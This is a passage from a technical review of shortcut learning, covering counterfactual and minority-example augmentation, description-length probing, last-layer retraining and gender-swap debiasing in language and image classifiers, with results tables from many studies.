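Sentiment classifiers trained on CORE's edits of film reviews were more accurate on text from three other sources than classifiers trained on human edits. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, they scored 90.8%, compared with 88.2%. Training on human edits gave better results on reviews that people had revised (88.5% compared with 86.4%), perhaps because the classifier had learned the editors' habits. Dixit and colleagues also found that several words in the human edits strongly predicted the label, a sign that different workers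 had made the same changes.

Some newer methods limit the edits instead. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a method in which a language model may change only the subject, action or setting of a premise, and other language models check the results. The method turns half of the neutral pairs into entailments and half into contradictions, to avoid making one label too common. These limits make the edits easier to check, but they may leave quantifiers and negation unedited, which is the problem Joshi and He identified.

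Plyler and Chi found that a procedure that starts with very noisy edits can, after several rounds, produce much cleaner data, in which the unwanted features are less predictive of the label.

Another remedy changes the training method so that the original examples can make up for what the edits miss. Fan and colleagues penalise a model unless the same classifier works well on both the originals and the edits. They also penalise differences between an original and its edit that have no effect on the prediction. With human edits, this raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on three other sets of reviews from 91.6% to 93.0%. The largest gain, 5.9 points, came with a set of automatic edits that had lowered RoBERTa's accuracy to 81.6%, from 90.3% when it was trained on the original reviews alone. The penalties raised it only to 87.5%, so leaving the automatic edits out would have worked better.

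## Does the model learn the intended feature or only drop the shortcut?

Even accurate, complete edits may only make a shortcut useless, and the model still has to find a better feature. After training on gender-swapped text, the coreference system of Zhao and colleagues lost its shortcut on the hardest WinoBias sentences but got no better at resolving them. BERT, however, improved even on constructions absent from the added sentences. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, suspected that models usually lose the shortcut without getting better at the task. They tested this on artificial data, where they could control exactly how often the shortcut and the core feature occurred together.

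### Number sequences with a planted shortcut

Each example is a sequence of ten numbers labeled 1 or 0. The shortcut is the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. The researchers tried four core features, each of which fully determines the label. The last column shows how hard each one is for the network to learn.

| Core feature | Shortened example | Description length (bits) |
|---|---|---:|
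| The number 1 occurs | 2 4 11 1 4 | 290 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 2 2 11 12 4 | 80,000 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 2 4 11 12 2 | 120,000 |
| Any two neighbouring numbers are equal | 11 12 2 2 4 | 250,000 |

The classifier is an LSTM (a network that reads a sequence one item at a time) with no pretraining. Apart from the special symbols, the test sequences use numbers that never occur in training, so memorising particular pairs of numbers doesn't help.

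The initial training set has 200,000 sequences. Half contain both the shortcut and the core feature and are labeled 1, and half contain neither and are labeled 0, so the shortcut always predicts the label. The researchers added between 0 and 100,000 counterexamples of each of two kinds. They tried 100 combinations of the two amounts with each core feature, usually from three random starting points. A few runs failed, leaving 1,191 trained networks.

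### Measuring difficulty in bits

The network can learn all four core features with an error below 7.5% when it trains on them directly, so final accuracy is a poor measure of which is harder to learn. The study instead uses minimum description length, following *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020).

Suppose that Alice and Bob have the same inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. They have no trained model at first, so Alice sends a first block of yes/no labels at one bit each. Both then train the same model on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain after every block, and the total cost is

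L = t₁ − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, the sum covers all later labels, and each p comes from the model trained on the blocks before it.

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 labels that arrive in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. For an easy feature, the model might give the correct label a probability of 0.9 after the first block and 0.99 after the second, so encoding all the labels would take about 154 bits. For a hard feature, it might still be guessing after the first block and reach 0.9 only after the second, which would take about 491 bits. The two models could still be equally accurate after training on all 1,000 labels.

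An experiment by Voita and Titov shows that accuracy can be misleading. A small network predicted parts of speech from vectors in the lowest layer of ELMo with 93.7% accuracy. Its accuracy rose to 96.3% when each word had a random tag that the network had to memorise. But sending the random tags took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones.

For the hardest number feature, Alice needs more bits with a model than the 200,000 she would need without one. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) attributes such totals to overfitting. A model trained on a small early block can be confidently wrong about the next one.

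### Two kinds of counterexample

A shortcut-only example contains the shortcut without the core feature, so its label is 0, while a core-only example contains the core feature without the shortcut, so its label is 1. Both are minority examples, but they rule out different mistakes. The table shows the percentage accuracy that several simple rules would achieve on each kind of sequence.

| The network answers 1 | Both features | Neither | Shortcut-only | Core-only |
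|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| if the shortcut is present | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| if the shortcut is absent | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| always | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| only if both features are present | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| if the core feature is present | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The fourth rule fits the initial data and every possible shortcut-only example, so without core-only examples, nothing in the training data favours the intended rule over it.

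Core-only examples are the harder kind to make for real tasks. In natural language inference, a program can fill templates to produce any number of pairs with high word overlap and without entailment, but a human usually has to write entailed pairs that have few words in common. Real data also contain many shortcuts at once, and an example free of all of them may be impossible because most words correlate slightly with some label.

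Jha and colleagues class the augmentation of both Zhao and colleagues and Min and colleagues as shortcut-only. This label fits Min and colleagues' inverted sentences well, but Zhao and colleagues' gender-swapped sentences less well. In "The developer corrected the secretary because he made a mistake", the wrong link, from "he" to the developer, has the shortcut without the core feature, while the right link, from "he" to the secretary, has the core feature without the shortcut. If the system judges each possible link separately, a single swapped sentence provides both kinds of counterexample.

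### What the networks learned

The researchers used regression to relate the number of added examples to accuracy on each kind of test sequence, controlling for the size of the training set and the balance of labels. These are the standardised coefficients:

| Added examples | Both features | Neither | Shortcut-only | Core-only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortcut-only | −0.44 | −0.11 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
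| Core-only | 0.28 | −0.72 | −0.14 | 0.46 |

Shortcut-only examples raised accuracy on shortcut-only sequences but had no significant effect on core-only sequences (p = 0.25). They also lowered accuracy on sequences with both features, which suggests that many networks just answered 0 more often when a 2 was present. Similarly, core-only examples lowered accuracy on sequences with neither feature.

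The results depended heavily on the core feature. When it was the presence of a 1, the networks learned the right rule even when sequences containing both features outnumbered shortcut-only ones 10,000 to 1. For the two features of medium difficulty, shortcut-only examples improved accuracy on core-only examples somewhat, but they improved accuracy on other shortcut-only examples three to five times as much.

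For the hardest feature, equal neighbours, adding shortcut-only sequences didn't improve core-only accuracy at all. Even when the training data contained as many of these as sequences with both features, the networks' predictions barely depended on the shortcut but depended only weakly on the core feature. In some runs the networks did learn the right rule, but only when the training data also contained very many core-only examples.

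As the number of core-only examples rose to about 2,000, or 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on sequences whose label is 1 and stayed flat or fell on those whose label is 0. Jha and colleagues interpret this as a move from the rule "no 2 means 0" towards "no 2 means 1", which still uses only the shortcut. With larger additions, all four accuracies rose together, which no rule based only on the shortcut can explain. Jha and colleagues describe similar but more variable trends for shortcut-only additions.

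A change of shortcut rule can't be the whole explanation, however. With 2,000 core-only sequences and 100,000 that have neither feature, only 2% of the sequences without a 2 have the label 1. A network that had learned only the shortcut would still answer 0 for all of them. The trained networks must have learned something else, which may have been particular pairs of numbers that were useful only in training. The researchers suggest this to explain a related result, in which adding shortcut-only examples could reduce accuracy when about 1% of the data was core-only.

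Testing on just the shortcut-only cases would therefore exaggerate the benefit of augmentation, while average accuracy would hide what the model had lost. HANS has the first problem because all its pairs have high word overlap, so it contains no core-only cases. A model could get a perfect score on it even if it rejected every entailment with low overlap.

The initial training set was always the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether the turning point depends on the number of examples (2,000) or their proportion (1%). It also included only one planted shortcut. When there are several, a model that stops relying on one may start relying on another, which *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls the Whac-a-Mole effect.

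### Why BERT did better

BERT's improvement on new constructions does not necessarily contradict these results, because Min and colleagues started from a much better position, partly because of their training data. About a third of MNLI's pairs are entailments, and very few of those have complete word overlap. MNLI therefore already had plenty of core-only examples, and the augmentation added the kind that was scarce.

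The other advantage was pretraining, which can make a core feature much easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues tested how much this matters by fine-tuning language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They built 20 datasets, each with a different pairing of core feature and shortcut. In one, the core feature is subject-verb agreement, and the shortcut is a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the shortcut.

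For each dataset, the researchers divided the description length of the shortcut by that of the core feature. A higher ratio means the core feature is easier to extract relative to the shortcut. They then found the smallest share of shortcut-only examples a model needed to become almost perfect. Models needed a smaller share when the ratio was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, a Google language model. When the core feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, some models learned it without any shortcut-only examples.

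Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't show that easier extraction causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by first training a model on parsing, which might make syntax easier to extract, and then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the original finding to reinforcement learning.

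The order of difficulty can also change with the network. In a repeat of the number experiment with a slightly different classifier, the hardest feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, not whether neighbouring numbers were. Difficulty therefore depends on both the feature and the model, so someone planning an augmentation can't infer it from the task alone.

These language tests also left out core-only sentences, which are hard to generate, so a model that accepted a sentence only when it had both features would again have passed. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, avoided this problem by using both kinds of counterexample in training and testing. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

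The fine-tuning data paired a grammatical feature, such as a main verb ending in "-ing", with a superficial one, such as the word "the". Up to 1% of the examples were counterexamples. On the test, a model scored 1 if it followed the grammatical feature and −1 if it followed the superficial one. A model that required both features would have scored 0.

Most versions could learn each grammatical feature when no other feature competed with it, even after little pretraining, but they needed much more pretraining to prefer it over a superficial feature. The versions pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words switched to the grammatical feature when between 0.3% and 1% of the examples were counterexamples, and the 1-billion-word version switched when between 0.1% and 0.3% were. The public version sometimes preferred the grammatical feature without any counterexamples. The 1-million-word version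 never completed the switch. On one task, where the superficial feature was capitalisation, it eventually stopped using capitalisation but never adopted the grammatical rule, much like the networks with the hardest number feature.

### Pretrained models still need minority examples

Pretrained models need fewer counterexamples, but they still need some. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compared models on two tasks. The first was inference, with MNLI for training and HANS as the challenge test. The second was deciding whether two questions have the same meaning, with question pairs from the website Quora for training and PAWS as the challenge test. PAWS contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", which use the same words but differ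 in meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT, base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT, large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa, base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

The gains on HANS came from a small number of pairs already in MNLI. The researchers counted 727 non-entailing pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, more than McCoy and colleagues had found, presumably because the two groups matched words differently. When the researchers removed the non-entailing pairs with the most overlap, most pretrained models eventually fell to around chance on HANS, while removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

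The models learned best the patterns that those pairs covered. About 85% of the 727 resemble the general overlap cases in HANS, and RoBERTa base scored 88.5% on those cases, compared with 63.9% on subsequence cases. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps models generalise from patterns that are rare in the training data, but not to patterns that are missing from it. BERT's gains on relative clauses after training on inverted sentences suggest that this conclusion is slightly too strict, though MNLI may have contained a few relevant examples.

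Pretraining hardly helped on PAWS, even though the Quora data contain 247 similar pairs. PAWS sentences are more complex and longer, averaging 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS. Training directly on 11,990 examples of either test quickly raised accuracy to 100% on HANS, but only slowly to around 90% on PAWS. A few hundred synthetic examples may therefore be enough for one shortcut but far too few for another, even when both involve word order.

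Training on related tasks at the same time raised BERT's PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Most of this gain also depended on minority examples. Removing 228 of them from the Quora data lowered the score to 38.2%.

### Which feature comes first

Minority examples also take longer to learn. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports a similar delay with coloured digits, where a network learns the colour quickly and the digit becomes dominant only later. Stopping training when average accuracy levels off could make augmentation look less effective than it is.

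According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), networks can rely more on a feature that is easier to pick up than on one that predicts the label better. This bias is inevitable in the simple nonlinear network the paper analyses, but not in a linear one. Linear models such as Joshi and He's may therefore make balanced data look more effective than it is.

*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) analyses how augmentation can change what a network learns first. In its setup, one part of each image shows one of K core features, such as a cow facing left or a cow facing right, and another part contains noise unique to that image. A network can fit the image by learning the feature or by memorising the noise.

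If a feature occurs in a share ρ of n images, the time needed to learn it is proportional to 1/ρ. The time needed to memorise an image is proportional to n/s, where s increases with the strength of the noise. Ignoring constants, the network learns the feature first if

ρ > s/n

If a feature is rarer than the threshold, the network memorises the images instead of learning it, after which the loss provides little gradient for learning anything more. With 1,000 images and s = 100, the threshold is 10%. If one of five core features occurs in 80% of the images and the others in 5% each, the network learns only the first. If augmentation then copies each image four times, once with each of the core features it lacks, there are 5,000 images and each feature occurs in 20% of them. The threshold falls to 2%, so the network learns all five. Shen and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer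 network.

They treat shortcuts only informally. At the start of training, how fast the network learns a shortcut depends on how much the shortcut's frequency differs between the two classes. Balancing these frequencies removes the shortcut's early advantage but doesn't make the core feature easier to learn. If that feature is very hard, memorisation may be the next fastest way to reduce the loss, which could explain what happened with equal neighbours in the number sequences.

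The proof also assumes that the noise in each copy is new to the network, but a counterfactual edit keeps most of the original. This is a disadvantage for an attribute swap, because the repeated material always has the same label and is easier to memorise. A label-flipping edit puts the same material under both labels, so memorising it should help much less.

Augmentation can also weaken a shortcut without making it less predictive. Shen and colleagues added a row of random pixels to the upper half of cat photos and the lower half of dog photos, then moved the row up or down by up to two pixels each time they trained the network on a photo. In two of the three arrangements they tested, the row stayed in its own half and predicted the animal as well as before. Yet the shifts improved accuracy on photos without the row, apparently because a moving row is harder to learn.

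Removing a shortcut can be enough to make a model use the core feature, if the model can readily learn that feature. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), adding a small patch to pictures of other objects changed an image classifier's prediction 33.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a classifier trained without the shortcut. Training on counterexamples reduced the rate to about 10.1%, a much larger drop than training on matched examples without the patch produced. Accuracy on automobiles, the class affected by the shortcut, rose from 48.3% to 80.5%.

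## Does augmentation change what the model represents?

Korakakis and colleagues claim that synthetic minority examples and reweighting mainly improve the classification layer, do not produce representations different from those of ERM, and can even reinforce shortcuts inside the model. Taken literally, the last two claims conflict, since a representation with a stronger shortcut is a different representation. They are compatible if these methods leave the representation of the core feature unchanged but can strengthen that of the shortcut.

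Izmailov and colleagues measured how well representations capture core features. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) measured how easily a probe can extract shortcuts. Neither study tested synthetic minority examples.

### Three separate questions

Suppose a bird classifier represents each image with two numbers, b for the bird and g for the background, and its classification layer adds them to get a score. Augmentation could change the layer so that it uses only b, or change the encoder so that g is always zero. The predictions would be identical, but the representation would still contain information about the background only in the first case. There are therefore three questions to answer, which need different tests.

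| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the representation contain the core feature? | Fit a new classification layer on balanced data and measure its worst-group accuracy. |
| Does the representation contain the shortcut? | Train a probe to predict the shortcut. |
| Do the predictions depend on the shortcut? | Change only the shortcut and see whether the predictions change. |

### Testing for the core feature

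Izmailov and colleagues compared ERM with several robustness methods, including group DRO. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

J(f) = max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of examples in group g, and the sum covers only those examples. After training, the researchers applied last-layer retraining to each network, using held-out images with equal numbers from every group. The background does not predict the bird in such data, so the new layer has little reason to use it. Its accuracy then depends mainly on how well the representation captures the bird. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, in per cent:

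| Training method | Original layer | Retrained layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 68.8 | 91.1 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 90.0 |

After last-layer retraining, Group DRO's lead of almost 22 points over ERM disappeared, and no robustness method beat ERM by more than one or two points on the other benchmarks. Group DRO therefore seems to help mainly by giving existing features better weights.

Waterbirds, however, is a poor test of what an encoder learns during training. An encoder trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) but not on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new classification layer. Fine-tuning the encoder on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%, which leaves little room to detect differences between training methods. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. Training the encoder made more difference on their other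 image datasets.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* comes closer to testing perfect augmentation. The researchers built versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. The 50% version resembles the result of flawless background swaps. They tested ERM classifiers on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey backgrounds, again measuring worst-group accuracy.

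| Background matches bird in training | Ordinary images | Grey background |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Balanced training data raised accuracy by 18 points on ordinary images but by only one point on grey backgrounds. The classifiers could already recognise the birds, so even flawless minority examples would have improved that ability little. This supports the claim about core features, at least for pretrained encoders and a feature as familiar as the shape of a bird.

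The same paper shows where minority examples can change the representation. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half, which served as the shortcut, and a car or truck in its bottom half, which was the core feature. When the digit always matched the label, the network scored 0% on its worst group, and even a new classification layer could not fully recover the difference between cars and trucks. When 1% of the training images broke the correlation, a new layer did almost as well as a network trained without the digits. When the core feature was easier, such as another pair of digits, a new layer did well even without minority examples in training. Minority examples seem to affect the encoder most when the core feature is hard and the original data contain almost no exceptions to the shortcut.

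Changing the training images can also make a representation worse. Izmailov and colleagues found that MixUp, an augmentation method that blends pairs of images, lowered worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining from 42% to 30% on satellite photographs. They suspect that blending such detailed images makes them too difficult to learn from. MixUp is not a counterfactual edit, but the result suggests that augmentation can affect more than the classification layer.

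### Limits of last-layer retraining

A retrained layer's accuracy depends on its new data as well as on the encoder. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining can help even when the held-out set is imbalanced. They found that retraining helped when the held-out set had a better group balance than the training set, and gave no improvement when the balance was the same. Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, that training squeezes the representations of each class together and that unseen examples avoid this. Given the effect of group balance, the 91.1% for ERM shows what its representation makes possible with balanced data, not that any new layer would ignore the background.

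A last layer retrained on balanced data may still use the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had coloured patches stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant cases did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, and it gave a weight of zero to 96% of the neurons in the representation. Heat maps suggested that some of the remaining neurons responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when there was one. A linear layer can only change the weight of such a neuron, so it can't separate the two features.

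The accuracies point to another possible problem:

| Lesion | No patch | Patch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benign | 77.7% | 95.8% |
| Malignant | 85.8% | 98.6% |

A patch should not make either kind of lesion easier to classify. But the researchers had to create the malignant images with patches, including the 60 they used for retraining, by pasting the patches on. The new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, in which case the synthetic minority examples gave it a new shortcut.

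### Compression of the overlap shortcut

Mendelson and Belinkov studied the word-overlap shortcut in BERT models trained on MNLI. They gave a linear probe the vector that BERT computes for a sentence pair and trained it to predict whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Half of the pairs had this property. Their main measure was compression:

C = L_uniform / L_online

L_online is the description length in bits using the probe, and L_uniform is the number of bits needed without it, at one bit per yes/no label. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of text-retrieval models, uses the same ratio to measure extractability. In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, the easy feature took 154 bits, a compression of 6.5, and the hard one took 491 bits, a compression of 2.0.

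The remedies in this study use a second, weaker model that tends to pick up shortcuts. One of them, debiased focal loss, multiplies the main model's loss on each example by

(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability that the weak model assigns to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of 0.0025. If the probability is 0.1, the weight is 0.81. The method therefore concentrates training on examples where the shortcut fails, but it adds no new ones.

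The table shows some of the results, with accuracy on the non-entailing overlap pairs in HANS.

| BERT model | Overlap compression | HANS accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training on MNLI | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0% |

Product of experts trains the main model on its predictions combined with the weak model's, and confidence regularisation trains it to be less certain where the weak model does well. Every remedy made BERT more accurate on these pairs and also made overlap easier to extract. Strengthening debiased focal loss by increasing γ raised compression further.

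The pattern did not always hold. On SNLI, two remedies lowered compression from 4.6 to 4.2 and 4.1 but raised accuracy on the HANS pairs. Across seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the correlation between compression and improved robustness ranged from −0.26 to 0.76, and each was calculated from only six to eight models. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) likewise found that most remedies made shortcuts easier to extract, but its own method, DCT, made them harder.

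Compression may be higher because reweighting can reverse a correlation. If ordinary high-overlap entailments get almost no weight, high overlap becomes a sign of non-entailment, and detecting it still reduces the loss. Synthetic examples that make both labels equally common among high-overlap pairs would remove this benefit, so a result from reweighting may not apply to them. Running the overlap probe on the BERT models that Min and colleagues trained on inverted sentences would be a more direct test.

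### The newer probing table

Korakakis and colleagues ran similar probes on BERT after training it on MNLI with eleven methods. One was their own method, InterpoLL, which mixes the representation of a majority example with that of a minority example from the same class. The other ten do not train on newly written or edited text either, so the table does not test their claim about synthetic examples. These are some of the compression scores:

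| Method | Overlap | Subsequence | Negation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Group DRO | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| CNC | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| InterpoLL | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

CNC, another earlier method, trains the encoder by comparing representations of different examples. It did not raise overlap compression, so not every earlier method makes shortcuts easier to extract.

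Several of the differences are also too small to interpret. Last-layer retraining leaves the encoder unchanged, so its scores should match ERM's, and the differences of up to 0.1 presumably reflect variation between runs. For overlap, ERM and InterpoLL differ by 0.2, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.3 for each. The increase for confidence regularisation is much clearer. Two other methods have identical means and standard deviations for all three shortcuts, which may be a copying error.

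### A direct test with gender-swapped text

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested the gender swaps introduced by Zhao and colleagues. They trained a RoBERTa-based coreference system on the original OntoNotes text or on a version with anonymised names, gender-swapped copies, or both.

To test for stereotypes about occupations, the researchers masked the pronoun in each WinoBias sentence and trained their probe to predict, from the representation of an occupation such as "secretary", whether that occupation is stereotypically male or female. They introduced occupations gradually, so that the probe always had to make predictions about ones it had not yet seen, because it could otherwise have memorised the few occupations in the test.

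They then froze each encoder and retrained its classification layer on the original, biased text to see how much of the bias a new layer could recover. They measured this bias as the gap in F1 between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Izmailov and colleagues had done the reverse, using balanced data to see whether a new layer could recover the core feature.

| Training text | Compression | Gap | Gap after retraining |
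|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Anonymised names | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Swapped copies | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Both changes | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 |

Training on swapped copies made stereotypes harder to extract from the model's representations. Encoding one label with the probe's help took about 0.67 bits, compared with 0.51 for the system trained on the original text. Swapping had also reduced the gap by 4.33 points, and 2.40 points of that reduction, or about 55%, remained after a new classification layer was trained on the original, biased text. With both changes, about 76% of the reduction remained. If augmentation had improved only the classification layer, training a new one on the original text should have restored nearly the whole gap.

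These results contradict the general claim of Korakakis and colleagues in the case of one method they cite. But some of the shortcut remained in the representation. Before any coreference training, RoBERTa's compression was only 0.96, so the probe did slightly worse than no probe. Training on the original text raised compression and made the stereotypes extractable, and adding swapped copies prevented only about half of that increase. Hall Maudslay and colleagues had similarly recovered old gender associations from word embeddings trained on swapped text.

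The experiment also does not show whether the core feature improved, because the probe did not test how well the representation captures who did what in a sentence. In the original experiment by Zhao and colleagues, average accuracy on the hardest WinoBias sentences hardly changed, which suggests that the core feature did not improve much.

Orgad and colleagues note that their findings differ from those of Mendelson and Belinkov, and suggest that social stereotypes may behave differently from accidental patterns in a dataset. The studies also used different remedies, as one edited the training data and the other changed the loss. Neither study varied the kind of shortcut and the kind of remedy separately, so either could explain the difference in findings.

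### Balancing without new examples

In a second task, Orgad and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from their biographies. They balanced men and women within each occupation by repeating some biographies (oversampling) or discarding some (subsampling). Separately, they tried deleting first names and gendered words (scrubbing). They did not try adding gender-swapped copies of the biographies for this task.

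To measure bias, they calculated how much more often the model correctly identified women than men in each occupation, then correlated this difference with the share of women in the occupation. A correlation of zero would mean no bias of this kind.

| Training data | Compression | Bias | Bias after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
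| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The subsampling results fit the claim about the classification layer well. Subsampling greatly reduced the bias, but training a new classification layer on the original data brought nearly all of it back. Training a classification layer on subsampled data without fine-tuning RoBERTa also gave a correlation of only 0.15, so the layer alone can make a large difference.

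Compression was roughly twice as high with oversampling as with ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa's compression was 10.12 before fine-tuning, so ordinary fine-tuning removed much of the gender information, and oversampling seems to have kept more of it. The higher compression therefore may not mean that oversampling strengthened the shortcut. The result also comes from repeated biographies, so it gives little reason to expect the same from edited ones.

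Scrubbing had the opposite effect to subsampling. It made gender much harder to extract but hardly reduced this measure of bias, although some other measures improved. A low compression score alone therefore doesn't show that a model treats men and women alike.

### Changes in the encoder's weights

Training a language model directly on swapped text can change its internal associations considerably. In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024) collected Wikipedia sentences that contained one gendered word, such as "aunt", and one word with a gender stereotype, such as "programming". They swapped the gendered words where necessary to make two versions, so that every sentence fitted the stereotype in one and contradicted it in the other. They then trained a copy of BERT on each version to predict masked words.

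One test measured how close male and female words were to words about science and art in each model's representations, with a positive score meaning a stereotypical association. The model trained on stereotypical text scored 0.93, and the model trained on the opposite text scored −0.75. The two texts differed only in their gendered words, so swapping those words must have caused most of the difference in scores.

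The effect was smaller on tests that covered a wider range of stereotypes. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50 would mean no bias, the two models scored 57.9 and 52.8, so even the second still slightly favoured stereotypes. The edits changed only the associations on the researchers' word list, which is the coverage problem again. Both texts were also deliberately one-sided, and the researchers masked the important words more often than others. Training on equal numbers of original and swapped sentences would probably have a weaker effect.

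Lutz and colleagues then looked for the weights responsible. They selected weights that differed between the two models and moved them in one model towards their values in the other. Changing less than 0.5% of the weights altered the measured bias. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the selected weights affect the model's associations.

Evidence from image models is weaker. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) fine-tuned models on synthetic images in which a person's gender had been changed, then compared how similar the representations were within each gender. This similarity differed between men and women by 0.02 to 0.04 after training on real images and by 0.00 to 0.03 with the synthetic ones, with one exception. These ranges overlap, so any change in the representation was small.

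### Present but unused

A probe can succeed even when the model does not use what the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property, and that later layers may ignore the property. In the biography experiment, for example, gender had a compression of 5.61 in a RoBERTa model with random weights. Biographies are full of words such as "she" and "his", and traces of these words survive even in an untrained network.

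A probe can predict a property well from information that the rest of the model barely uses. If the property changes one number in the representation by only 0.01, a probe can multiply that number by 100, even if the rest of the model gives it almost no weight. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows theoretically that ordinary least-squares probes amplify directions in which the representation varies little when these happen to correlate with the property. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, reduces the problem. Description length also gives some protection, because a probe that relies on accidental correlations in one block of data will predict the next block badly.

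Changing the shortcut in the input tests whether the model uses it. Xing and colleagues ran this test on chest X-rays and found that augmentation made the classifier rely much less on beam direction, at least in edited images. The classifier's representation may still have encoded beam direction, but they did not measure this.

### When a leftover shortcut matters

A shortcut that remains in the representation is fairly harmless if the classification layer doesn't use it and nobody changes the model. It becomes a risk when someone uses the encoder for another task, because the new classification layer may learn to use the shortcut if it helps predict the new labels. Fine-tuning can also change the encoder itself. Orgad and colleagues therefore advise developers to inspect a supposedly debiased model before reusing it.

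Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, trained BERT on gender-swapped text and then fine-tuned it on inference or toxicity data, varying the share of sentences that contained female words. Fine-tuning usually increased the bias again, to as much as about 55 on StereoSet, where 50 means no bias. The lowest scores after fine-tuning were about the same as the augmented model's score before it. Smaller fine-tuning datasets brought back less bias.

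Liu and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to see what had changed inside BERT. This method estimates how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular component. They replaced "nurse" with "man" in sentences such as "The nurse is great" and estimated how much each attention head contributed to the change in the odds of "he" rather than "she" as the next word. Augmentation had not reduced the bias in every head, and fine-tuning the same augmented model on three tasks produced three different patterns across the heads. Liu and colleagues propose a fine-tuning penalty that helps preserve the heads that augmentation had corrected.

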